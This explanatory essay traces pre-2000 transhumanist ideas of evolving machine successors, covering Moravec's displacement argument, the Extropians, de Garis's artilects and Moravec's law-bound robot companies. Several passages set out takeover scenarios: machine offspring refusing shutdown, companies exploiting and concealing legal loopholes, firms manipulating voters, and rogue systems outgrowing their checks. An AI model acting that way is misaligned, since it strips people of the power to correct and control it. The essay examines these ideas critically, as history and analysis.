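# Evolving machine successors in transhumanist writing before 2000: Moravec, the Extropians and de Garis

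## What did it mean, before 2000, to say that machines would evolve?

Between the late 1970s and 2000, a few engineers and futurists described a future in which intelligent machines take over from human beings, compete with one another, spread through space and continue to evolve there. Several of them belonged to the transhumanist movement, which hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The idea was much older. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving towards mastery over people, and J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that human brains in mechanical bodies would one day settle space. The later writers could cite working robots and a theory of evolution that biologists had by then stated in very general terms.

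Transhumanist writers before 2000 used "evolve" in three senses, which they seldom kept apart. It could mean that engineers would breed machines instead of designing them, that machines would follow humanity as humanity had followed the apes, or that finished machines would compete until those better at surviving and copying themselves filled the world. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

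### The writers and how they knew one another

Hans Moravec joined Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1980 and worked on helping robots find their way around rooms. In the 1980s his laboratory developed a way to map a robot's surroundings from noisy sensor readings, by dividing the space into cells and adding up the evidence that each was empty or full. By the time of his article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the goal was a navigation unit that could steer a fork-lift truck or a floor cleaner for six months without a serious mistake. The same article ends with superintelligent robots displacing the human race. His book *Mind Children* (1988) had already brought this combination of practical robotics and human displacement to a wide public.

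The Extropians, a libertarian circle centred in California, were among his admirers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, traced the group to the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow launched in August 1988 with a run of fifty copies. More was a philosophy student from Bristol, born Max O'Connor; according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he changed his name to show that he wished always to improve. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and by 1997 the magazine had several thousand subscribers. The Observer (1995) described the members as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Their politics matter here because people who trust markets to produce good order without a planner are likely to look kindly on competition among machines.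 More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a recruiting notice for the group's organisation, lists machine intelligence as a topic alongside competing currencies and the abolition of income tax.

Moravec and the Extropians knew each other's work well. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* shows that More, under his old name, reviewed *Mind Children* in the magazine's second issue. Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993) later appeared in the magazine. In 1996 More told the mailing list, in *Moravec interview in Rage*, that he had published a conversation with Moravec.

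Hugo de Garis received a doctorate in Brussels in January 1992 for work on using evolutionary algorithms to build complex systems. He then moved to Japan, where he later headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. His 1997 seminar notice, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, gives the group's target as an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He had warned where such work would lead before the project began, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), written in May 1989. He used "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. The Extropians saw his ideas as related to Moravec's. After *Wired* interviewed him, Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) summarised the interview for the Extropians' mailing list and compared his forecast with Moravec's.

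Eliezer Yudkowsky came out of the mailing list. In September 1998 he argued there with the economist Robin Hanson about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). Hanson doubted that growth would explode. Yudkowsky answered that once technology can raise intelligence, each advance speeds up the next, and that with as much computing power as a brain and a Manhattan Project he could probably build a transhuman mind within five years. A year later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), he asked the list how the Extropy Institute had found its first funders and volunteers, and where he could read its charter. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July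 2000. Its chief subject was "seed AI", which Yudkowsky defined in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself.

### What a population needs in order to evolve

Biologists had a compact answer to the question of what counts as evolving. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

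1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential success: the differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed or fail.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change, and this process is called selection. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) thought this was perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also proposed refined versions.

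The conditions do not mention genes, or even life. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could be cultural, and he cited experiments in which bare RNA molecules, copied by an enzyme in a test tube, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows their copying. With the chemical present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took one minute.

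Firms can meet the conditions too. Suppose two bakery chains start with the same number of shops, and every new shop learns its methods from an older shop in the same chain. One chain's training method lets it grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other chain grows by 5 per cent. After fifty years the faster chain is about ten times the size of the slower, since (1.10/1.05)^50 ≈ 10.2, and its training method has spread from half of all the shops to about ten in eleven. This can happen without either chain taking customers from the other. Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat: shortage strengthens selection but is not part of its definition. Inheritance is necessary, however. If each new shop invented its own methods, the faster chain's advantage would last only as long as the shops that had it.

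Even if selection can occur among firms or robots, it may not matter much there. Lewontin complained that there were too many theories of selection above and below the level of the organism and almost no direct evidence for them.

Mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they will help, and most do not. A bakery manager changes the training because she expects an improvement, and she can copy a rival chain's method directly. The Extropians called this kind of change "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson said that cultural evolution is Lamarckian. John Clark, another member of the list, replied that all evolution would be Lamarckian for an artificial intelligence, because its body and its culture would be equally open to editing, and that this was why it would change so fast. Hanson agreed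 that change would be faster, other things being equal, but asked how much faster and whether other things were equal.

Neither man's point rules out selection. Foresight changes where the variants come from and wastes fewer of them, but two carefully planned firms can still grow at different rates. Foresight also changes the explanation of the result. Machines will have the traits their designers wanted if the designers predict well, but if they predict badly, the remaining traits will be the ones that happened to last.

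### Three claims under one word

De Garis's engineering is the clearest case of evolution as a way to build machines. In *CAM-Brain* (1996), he called the approach "evolutionary engineering". His neural circuits grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed local rules. He wrote the rules by hand, more than 11,000 for the two-dimensional version, and evolved the strings of growth signals (extend, turn left, split and so on) that directed how each circuit spread through the grid. The computer grew a circuit from each string, ran it, scored its behaviour, then mutated and recombined strings and began again. He estimated that hardware he hoped to have soon could take 100 strings through 100 generations in about a minute.

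Evolving machines was attractive because nobody had to understand the product. De Garis argued that as long as a circuit's score on its task keeps rising, its internal complexity is irrelevant, so engineers can build things too complicated to design. He admitted that this might not be good science, because the results tend to be black boxes. His own results were modest: circuits that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck and mate, and a simple artificial retina that measured the velocity of a moving line. These successes are thin evidence that the method would scale to a brain, because general intelligence, unlike these tasks, has no obvious score.

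This is closer to pigeon breeding than to evolution in the wild, because the experimenter decides what counts as success. Finney wondered in his summary whether "directed evolution" might be a better name.

Moravec used the idea of evolution even more loosely. He thought robotics could retrace the history of animal nervous systems in small steps, each one a product useful enough to sell. Engineers would supply the changes, and buyers would do much of the selecting. To estimate the pace, he compared the memory of large computers since 1940 with the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Each decade of computing matched about a hundred million years of animal history, so computer memory was growing ten million times faster than nervous systems had. He conceded that equating one bit with one neuron was arbitrary, but noted that a different match would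 not change the growth rate. That rate measures only storage, however, and doesn't show whether programs would improve as quickly.

The claim that machines are the next stage after humanity is different because it combines a forecast with a judgement. Moravec forecast that robots would do essential work better and more cheaply than people and so displace them, perhaps from existence. He judged that this need not alarm anyone much, since the robots would be our "mind children" and people should "bow out" once they could no longer contribute. De Garis went further and asked whether humanity might have a moral duty to begin "the next major phase in evolution". The theory of selection does not support that phrase, because Lewontin's conditions include no sequence of stages. A lineage that loses its eyes in a dark cave has evolved, just as one that gains eyes has. Moravec knew this, and in his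 account new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex, and only the upper limit of complexity tends to rise, because the simple end of the range is already crowded.

The selection argument is that competition among machines, more than anyone's intention, will determine what machines are like in the long run. Moravec distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people might induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint, and he expected the future to belong to the wild ones. The argument appealed partly because it seemed to allow prediction without understanding. Finney observed that a butterfly knows nothing of human thought but still does well to avoid large animals, including humans. He suggested that people could perhaps use Hanson's reasoning from selection to learn a few true things about minds they could never follow.

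De Garis reached the argument through the limits of foresight. An artilect that redesigns itself can judge most changes by its existing goals. But its design must have top-level structures that no higher structure judges, and if the artilect alters those, it has no standard left for judging whether the change is an improvement. De Garis wrote that living things face the same problem and that their only measure is survival. He thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no other measure. In that case they would experiment on themselves more or less blindly, and the experiments would produce offspring that might refuse to let their parents shut them down. The offspring would use up scarce resources, so the artilects would have to limit the experiments, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into space.

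De Garis's argument depends mostly on the step from one artilect to many. A single machine that modifies itself is not a population, and it could leave its highest goals unchanged for exactly the reason de Garis gave. Selection requires several machines that differ in ways they pass on, and nobody able to stop the less welcome ones from multiplying. Within a few pages, de Garis moved from self-experiment as a method of improvement, to competition for resources among offspring, to the next phase of cosmic evolution. He treated each as following from the last, but none does. An engineer can evolve a circuit that is only ever used to run a vacuum cleaner. One carefully designed system could replace humanity and then never change again, and robots could compete fiercely as products while people went on choosing which to buy.

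### Uploads, superintelligence and singletons

Some Extropian terms name things that would alter one of Lewontin's conditions. An upload is a human mind that has been copied into a computer. Moravec called this copying "downloading" or "transmigration". In answers posted to the Extropian list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described uploading as scanning a brain's connections and running the same computations on a machine. He noted that uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so resources would soon run short unless something limited the copying. Inheritance would be almost perfect, since a copy would start with everything its original had learned.

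Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A human mind running a thousand times faster would be superintelligent only in a weak sense. The strong sense requires a better kind of mind, because no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into a person's. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is one program, a network of computers or an augmented human brain, so it does not settle how many superintelligences there will be. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom gave nearly the same definition and argued that machines would meet it within the first third of the twenty-first century.

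Replying to Yudkowsky on the list in September 1998, Bostrom defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physical laws and its own standards. Yudkowsky had taken the idea to imply a world without competition. Bostrom corrected him, saying that a singleton might choose to keep a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself, where selection would continue on terms the singleton had set. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) later defined the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

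When the 1998 discussion wound down, members of the list still disagreed about whether superintelligent machines would escape selection, with or without a singleton. One member, Mitchell Porter, announced that he had resolved the remaining questions by flipping a coin, and that the singleton thesis was correct.

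## Why did Moravec expect machines to displace people?

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay from his graduate years at Stanford, Moravec explained why he expected machines to take over from people. An early version is dated July 1976. The science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed it in February 1979, according to his publication list, *Hans P. Moravec*.

Most of the essay is about computing power. Moravec was trying to make a vehicle with a television camera find its way around obstacles, and his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed several minutes for each picture. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each covering a whole million-point image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds over one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). He also compared how many different states a brain and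 a PDP-10 could reach in a second, and again found a gap of a few million. He rounded both figures to a million.

Moravec thought the gap would close in about ten years. At the time, the parts for a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000. If prices fell a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, a million of these computers would cost $1 million.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to an earlier paper, McCarthy doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power. He also thought that existing computers might manage it with good enough programs. He pointed out that, by Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does with a single picture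 in 160,000 seconds, about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, somebody could leave a program running overnight and show human-quality vision on one picture, but nobody had done so.

Moravec's partial answer was that speed matters for finding the right program as well as for running it. He needed to process tens of pictures to judge each change to his code, and he could not try ideas that would have slowed his runs by another factor of ten. McCarthy himself acknowledged that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include the millionfold increase.

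Moravec did not expect the programs to be especially hard to write. Evolution had produced clever animals separately among octopuses, birds and mammals without foresight, so he inferred that engineers, who have foresight, could write clever programs. These animals are good evidence that moderate cleverness arises easily, but weaker evidence that human-level thought does, since it evolved once.

### The displacement argument

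In the essay's last section Moravec supposed that the machines had arrived and asked what would follow. His answer rests on five premises:

1. Machines will match people in thinking, sensing and handling things. Fifteen years after the first such machine, one will cost about as much as a pocket calculator.
2. They will be cheaper than people to produce and keep, so the same resources will support more of them.
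3. They will work as programmers and engineers on their own design, and nothing suggests that human ability is an upper limit.
4. They can live in space without air, gravity or shielding.
5. Societies compete much as organisms do, and those that expand fastest end up dominating.

Moravec expected the first settlements in space to contain both people and machines. As the machines improved, the people would become a "parasitic drag", and settlements with fewer of them would grow faster. In the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

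Suppose two colonies start at the same size. One contains only machines and doubles every year. The other also has to build and run homes for people, and doubles every two years (these growth rates are illustrative, not Moravec's). After twenty years the all-machine colony has grown about a million-fold and the mixed colony about a thousand-fold, so the mixed colony makes up about 0.1 per cent of the total. After forty years its share is about one part in a million.

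The mixed colony has not lost anybody, though. If people remain the same fraction of it, their number has grown 1,024-fold. Moravec wrote in a companion essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), that humans would not necessarily become fewer, only that machines would multiply faster. People would disappear only if the colonies ran short of something they both need. That could happen quickly. A thousand tonnes of machinery that doubled every year would outweigh the Earth in about 62 years. From then on, one colony could grow only by using material or sunlight that another needed. Moravec had this competition in mind when he called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche".

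In the example, the machines only have to be able to do everything that the people did, because a colony that removed its people any earlier would stop functioning. They don't need superhuman intelligence. Once they can do all the work, a difference in cost is enough for them to displace people. Self-improvement widens that difference and makes it harder for people to catch up later. Space matters because people there need air and gravity that would be free on Earth, which makes them expensive. Moravec pointed out that the Apollo programme put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion.

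Moravec's conclusion depends most on the premise about competition, which he supported least. The two colonies must pass their mix of people and machines on to the colonies they establish, or the difference between them will not last. Something must also keep the machine colony growing. In the companion essay, robot factories in the asteroids exist because selling their output would make their owner very rich. A factory with customers grows until the customers have enough. The ratio goes to zero only if some colonies keep building more of themselves when nobody is buying. Moravec could reply that one such colony is enough, since it would soon outgrow all the others, and that is right if nobody can stop it. By 1993 he thought people on Earth could stop it, at least locally, by taxing and policing robot companies, and he placed the unlimited growth in space.

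In the companion essay, Moravec argued against refusing to build the machines, first for a single country and then for all of humanity. If the United States alone halted technical progress, the Soviet military would defeat it or its trading partners would outcompete it. If all of humanity halted, a virus, asteroid or exploding star would eventually destroy it, because only a large and capable civilisation can deal with such threats. The first argument fails if rival countries can agree to halt and check that everyone complies. The second is too weak for his conclusion, because asteroids and exploding stars threaten people on timescales of millions of years. They give people a reason to become more capable eventually, but no reason to do so within a lifetime or to hand space over to machines that have no use for people.

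### Culture takes over from genes

In *Mind Children*, Moravec placed his forecast within the long history of inherited information. For billions of years, DNA was the only store of this information. Then animals that could learn, and later people who could talk and write, began to pass on information outside their genes, and this second stock grew far faster. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec compared the minds of machines in 1900 to those of bacteria, and the minds of machines in the 1980s to those of insects.

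Culture has so far depended on human bodies, but Moravec expected that to end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and, as he put it, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called the future that would follow "postbiological", or even "supernatural", in a sentence that D. Rasmus highlighted in his review of the book.

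Moravec called this a new "genetic takeover". The phrase came from Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which copied their own irregularities as they grew. In his theory, organic molecules began as useful additions to the clay, became better than it at carrying inherited information, and eventually did without it. In Moravec's version, people correspond to the clay and machines to the organic molecules. He used the phrase again in the subtitle of *Human Culture* (1989), a chapter in a volume on artificial life.

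The analogy explains how machines could carry on without people, but not why people would disappear. Genes can survive without a role in culture, as those of bacteria do. If civilisation no longer needed human DNA, people would still have children. To conclude that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change", Moravec still needed the 1978 premises about faster growth and a shared niche. Similarly, Cairns-Smith's clay would have vanished from living things because organisms that relied on organic molecules did better than those that relied on clay, not simply because the molecules could work without it.

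McCarthy read the manuscript and sent comments. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he complained that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers involved wishful thinking and that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge this.

### Moving a mind into a machine

In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec called it an "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area. He did not want to be left behind, so he proposed mind transfer. He had first considered genetic engineering but dismissed it because a redesigned human would still be made of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. In *After Life* he called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot".

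His alternative was an operation he first described in the 1978 essay. The patient lies awake, with the skull open, beside a computer as powerful as a brain but with no program. A robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that simulates it. Fine wires feed the program the same signals the neurons receive. The surgeon then puts tiny relays around the clump so the patient can press a button to switch from the neurons to the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end the skull is empty, and the patient has never lost consciousness.

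Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, or 400 million clumps of 100, so the operation would take more than twelve years at one clump a second. In the 1989 version the surgeon works faster, using a hand covered in microscopic instruments to scan, simulate and remove the brain one layer at a time. The abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

Pressing the button can expose a bad simulation, but it can't show that a perfect one preserves the person. If the simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, as intended, the rest of the brain will behave as before, and the patient will report no difference whether or not anything has been lost. Moravec thought nothing would be lost, because he took the essence of a person to be a pattern of information. Someone who thinks that a person is a particular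 living body will say that the same operation slowly kills the patient and leaves a very good impostor.

If it works, the new mind has a speed control, and at a thousand times the old speed a month feels like a lifetime. It can copy itself, store backups and travel to other planets as a laser beam. Moravec expected such a mind to edit itself almost at once, starting with boredom, which would otherwise make the extra speed unbearable. It would also need more short-term memory to follow its longer trains of thought.

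These changes would deal with the cost problem in the displacement argument, because a person who runs on a computer needs no air, food or gravity. But the transferred minds would still compete with each other. Moravec reasoned that no mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so each would have to choose what to keep. Other minds would usually have better skills, and the temptation to swap one's own for theirs would be "overwhelming". As people exchanged memories and abilities, each would come to remember mostly other people's experiences. In his 1978 essay, Moravec described the outcome as a "gradual erosion of individuality" and an "incredibly potent community mind".

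Moravec wanted the combined mind to include other species as well. Whales, elephants and perhaps giant squid could contribute their thoughts, and simpler organisms could contribute the information in their DNA. The mind would spread from the Sun, turning lifeless matter into thinking matter, and if it met another such mind, the two might negotiate a merger.

Mind transfer was supposed to let individuals keep up with the machines, but in Moravec's account the individuals do not last. In 1978 he asked only for a way to keep "our essential humanness, at least temporarily until we think of something better". The pressure that first removes human bodies then breaks up human minds, because a mind that refuses to trade its skills falls behind those that trade. In the long run, only the memories and abilities that other minds want to copy survive. Moravec saw a precedent in sexual reproduction, where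 each organism is a temporary combination of genes that will be reshuffled in the next generation.

### How the date moved

Moravec revised both his estimate of the brain's computing power and his date for when machines would match it. He compared his forecasts in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), the preface to his book *Robot*, and again in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When he wrote | Power needed to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
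|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | a million PDP-10s, about 1 trillion operations a second | a million linked microprocessors | about 1988 |
| End of the 1970s | the same | a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | a $10,000 personal computer | about 2028 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | a $1,000 computer | about 2038 |

Moravec based the 1988 figure on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Each of its million output fibres carries about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions per result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's rate by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. For the 1998 book he used the volume ratio alone,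 which gave 100 trillion.

The date changes little whether the right multiplier is 1,000 or 100,000. Moravec found that a given amount of computing had become about a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the multiplier moves the date by less than seven years, and the full hundredfold range moves it by about thirteen.

Computing got cheaper, as Moravec had predicted, but AI was delayed because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. For decades their machines ran at about a million instructions a second. A project on the scale of Apollo might have linked a million microprocessors, but nobody funded one. When faster machines reached laboratories in the 1990s, robots soon began to drive long distances, which had seemed impossible. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued from this pattern that AI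 tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. He forecast that cheap machines would have hardware equivalent to the brain in the 2020s.

In August 2000 the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick pointed out on the Extropians' mailing list that Moravec's predicted date kept getting later. It had been 2030 in *Mind Children* and 2040 in *Robot*, and the BBC was now reporting 2050. Yudkowsky replied that "it all balances out", because his own estimate had moved from 2030 to 2020 to 2010.

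### Four generations of robots

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec described four generations of "universal" robots, each lasting about a decade, that would lead to human ability. He measured their computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

First-generation robots (2000 to 2010, 1,000 MIPS) would have the brainpower of a reptile. They would map a room, find objects and run programs for jobs such as cleaning or warehouse deliveries, but they could not learn new skills. If a kitchen counter was too cramped for a step in a recipe, the owner would have to clear it or get new software. A second-generation robot (2010 to 2020, 30,000 MIPS, like a small mammal) would make several false starts and then probably work out how to do the step, because it would repeat actions that succeeded and drop those that failed.

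Moravec expected third-generation robots (2020 to 2030, a million MIPS, comparable to a monkey) to practise tasks in a simulated world before trying them in the real one, and to copy a task after watching somebody do it. The fourth generation (2030 to 2040, three million MIPS) would reason about the simulation as people do. Owners could give these robots vague instructions such as "earn a living" or "make more robots", and the robots would work out how to carry them out.

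At each step of the scheme, supercomputers at the factory do some job for one generation of robots, such as learning or planning, and ten years later the next generation has enough power on board to do that job itself. The numbers are a little generous, since in the same article Moravec put the human brain at ten trillion operations a second, and three million MIPS is only three trillion.

Moravec expected reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement. By 1993 desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but the best robots for moving the pieces were complicated and unreliable. Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and most of the brain is well organized for it, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people aren't very good at it. "But until recently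 we had no competition to show us up," he wrote. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*, gives the same explanation, that finding food and escaping predators depended on recognition and navigation, not arithmetic.

### The record in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In January 2025, Nvidia launched a $1,999 graphics card that performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That matches his 1998 figure for a whole brain, at about the price and date he predicted.

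Machine reasoning advanced faster than Moravec expected when he dated human-level reasoning in robots to the 2030s. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by 2026 AI systems were settling research questions that mathematicians had left open. He correctly predicted that machines would master reasoning before housework, but he was wrong about how. In 1989 he thought artificial neural networks were best suited to simple learning of the kind slugs can do, and he bet on robotics, with machines retracing animal evolution from the bottom up. The strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned mostly from text. Training them also took enormous computers, far beyond his estimate for a brain, which is hard to reconcile with his 1993 remark that rational thought was only about a millionth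 of the problem. No one has successfully demonstrated that the computers of 1976 were enough, as McCarthy hoped they might be.

Perception has turned out to be easier for computers than Moravec's contrast suggests. They now recognise faces, speech and everyday objects well, and driverless taxis carry passengers through American cities. Using hands in an untidy room is still difficult. In 1989 he imagined people buying one robot that could run programs to clean bathrooms, cook from fresh ingredients and weed the lawn, and in 1993 he thought that second-generation robots might become the largest industry on Earth. Neither has happened. His forecast of small home vacuum robots by 2005 came true about three years early. Seegrid, the company he started in 2003, built vehicles that steered by camera using about a billion operations a second. Moravec had classed that much computing power as "reptile"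 in 1993, but by 2004 he had raised his estimate of the brain's power and compared it to a guppy's.

In the 1998 preface, Moravec guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". It was too bold about robot bodies and too timid about reasoning. The difference matters because his displacement argument depends on machines that don't need people at all. The asteroid factories of 1978 have to mine, refine, build and make their own repairs without human help. A colony whose computers can prove theorems but whose robots cannot replace a worn bearing would still need some people.

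## What did Moravec think would govern robots beyond Earth?

Moravec thought that human law could govern robots on Earth for some time, and that competition would govern them everywhere else. He developed this idea in *The Age of Robots*, the 1993 article that also describes his four generations of robots. He presented the article at the Extropy Institute's first conference in April 1994 and reused the title for the fifth chapter of *ROBOT* (1998).

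### Companies with the law built in

Moravec's plan for Earth starts from an economic problem. Once robots do all the farming and manufacturing, people can still earn a living by entertaining and looking after one another, but only if money reaches them from the industries that make food and goods. Today that money comes from workers in those industries, who spend their wages. Robots would not spend money this way, since they have no use for haircuts or concerts. In the extreme case, Moravec wrote, the robots would fill warehouses with necessities that nobody could afford.

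The companies' owners would still have dividends to spend, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate a hereditary class of owners. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to expand the American pension system. Voters would tax the robot companies, distribute the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age until people received pensions from birth. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he had "free-market reflexes" but saw no alternative to redistribution.

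Human voters would have to control companies far cleverer than themselves. Ordinary company law would help. A corporation can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, so competitors may drive it out of business and courts may dissolve it. Robots would not get the vote. Moravec had few qualms about this, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. Taxes would be a company's largest expense, and to pay them it would have to keep inventing things people wanted, since ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much. If a community taxed too heavily, its companies would move to other communities.

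Moravec relied most on building the law into the companies' motives. A company would have powerful reasoning and simulation programs to work out what it could do, and much simpler modules to mark each simulated outcome as good or bad. Legislators would control the marking. If the planning programs found that the company could ruin a rival by spreading lies about its products, the modules containing the law of fraud would mark the simulated result as very bad, and the company would drop the plan much as a person drops the idea of eating something rotten. Moravec compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, but thought it might take the entire body of corporate law, with weights for settling conflicts between rules.

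Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of the rules at first, so people would need to tune the rules for a while. After that, he thought, the companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". But tuning only fixes the loopholes people notice. A company that found a profitable loophole and foresaw that legislators would close it would have a reason to keep quiet, unless its laws also made it want to report loopholes. Moravec's list of clauses includes no duty to report them.

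Moravec thought accident or malice might still produce a company with unpleasant goals, so "police" clauses would make the lawful companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competing firms.

The defence depends on many companies having roughly similar strength. If one of a hundred equal companies turned rogue and kept doubling its strength while the others stood still, it would need fewer than seven doublings to match the other ninety-nine combined. The others would have more than six years to respond if it doubled every year, but less than a week if it doubled every day. Moravec assumed a steady race in which no company gets far ahead, and the anti-trust clauses help to keep it that way. But the clauses apply to companies that are already large, and a small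 company might make a sudden advance in intelligence.

Having many companies also does not protect against a mistake they all share. If every company has the same core laws and those laws have a gap, the others will not recognise a company that exploits the gap as an outlaw.

In the 1993 article Moravec described another weakness, though he did not present it as one. To win customers, companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". As voters, these people would also write the laws and set the taxes that apply to companies, so a company would have both the skill and the motive to influence them. Moravec reused most of the article in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) but left this passage out and added no safeguard in its place.

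Moravec thought people could be dangerous too, because someone who replaced body and brain with machinery could become as powerful as a company without having any law built in. He thought a ban would drive such people underground, while complete freedom would let them trample the planet. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. Voters might also let them leave behind a copy of themselves, edited to prefer staying on Earth.

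When *Robot* came out, the reviewer for The Globe and Mail at first worried that Moravec the libertarian had become "Moravec the authoritarian", but then decided that the regulation was a way to move superintelligences off the Earth so that they could compete and evolve in space. That is a fair reading, because the rules protect the retired population on Earth and Moravec did not want to extend them any further.

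### How a company or a person becomes an Ex

Companies would go to space for business reasons. Voters would heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, but companies could not survive in Earth's markets without doing large and dangerous research. A company would therefore send a small "seed" factory to an asteroid, where robots would use local material and sunlight to build a laboratory of almost any size. The laboratory would send product designs to Earth and receive market news.

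Some laboratories would outlive their parent companies. Moravec called such a laboratory an "Ex", the same word he used for a human who had left under the severance scheme. Ex-companies, unlike ex-humans, would have built-in law, but it would matter less and less. They would rarely deal with the customers, voters and tax collectors that most of the law is about, and they would keep redesigning themselves without human approval.

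A company might not let its laws fade in this way. If it has no desire to cheat, it also has no desire to become a company that cheats, so it would carefully preserve its laws through every redesign. The Singularity Institute later built its plans around a goal system that protects itself like this. Moravec's companies are willing to die for the law, so voters could also require an orphaned division to shut itself down, though his clauses don't include this requirement. Neither measure would affect the ex-humans, however, and one lineage without built-in law is enough to start the competition he described.

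### An ecology with parasites

Moravec expected Exes to specialise as species do. Some would hold territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for the nearest stars. They would clash occasionally, but he thought minds with so much foresight would settle most disputes by compromise, surrender, joint venture or merger. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes divide or send out seed colonies. They would trade inventions, skills and entire personalities. He compared this to the free-for all in a drop of pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures might be as large as planets.

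There would also be parasites, many of which would begin as parts of larger beings. For example, a fault might cause a program that handles an Ex's communications to use a little of the Ex's energy to copy itself. If some copies went out with messages to neighbouring Exes, the copies that spread best would become the most common, whether or not they helped their hosts. Exes that constantly traded skills and personalities would give such a program many ways to spread.

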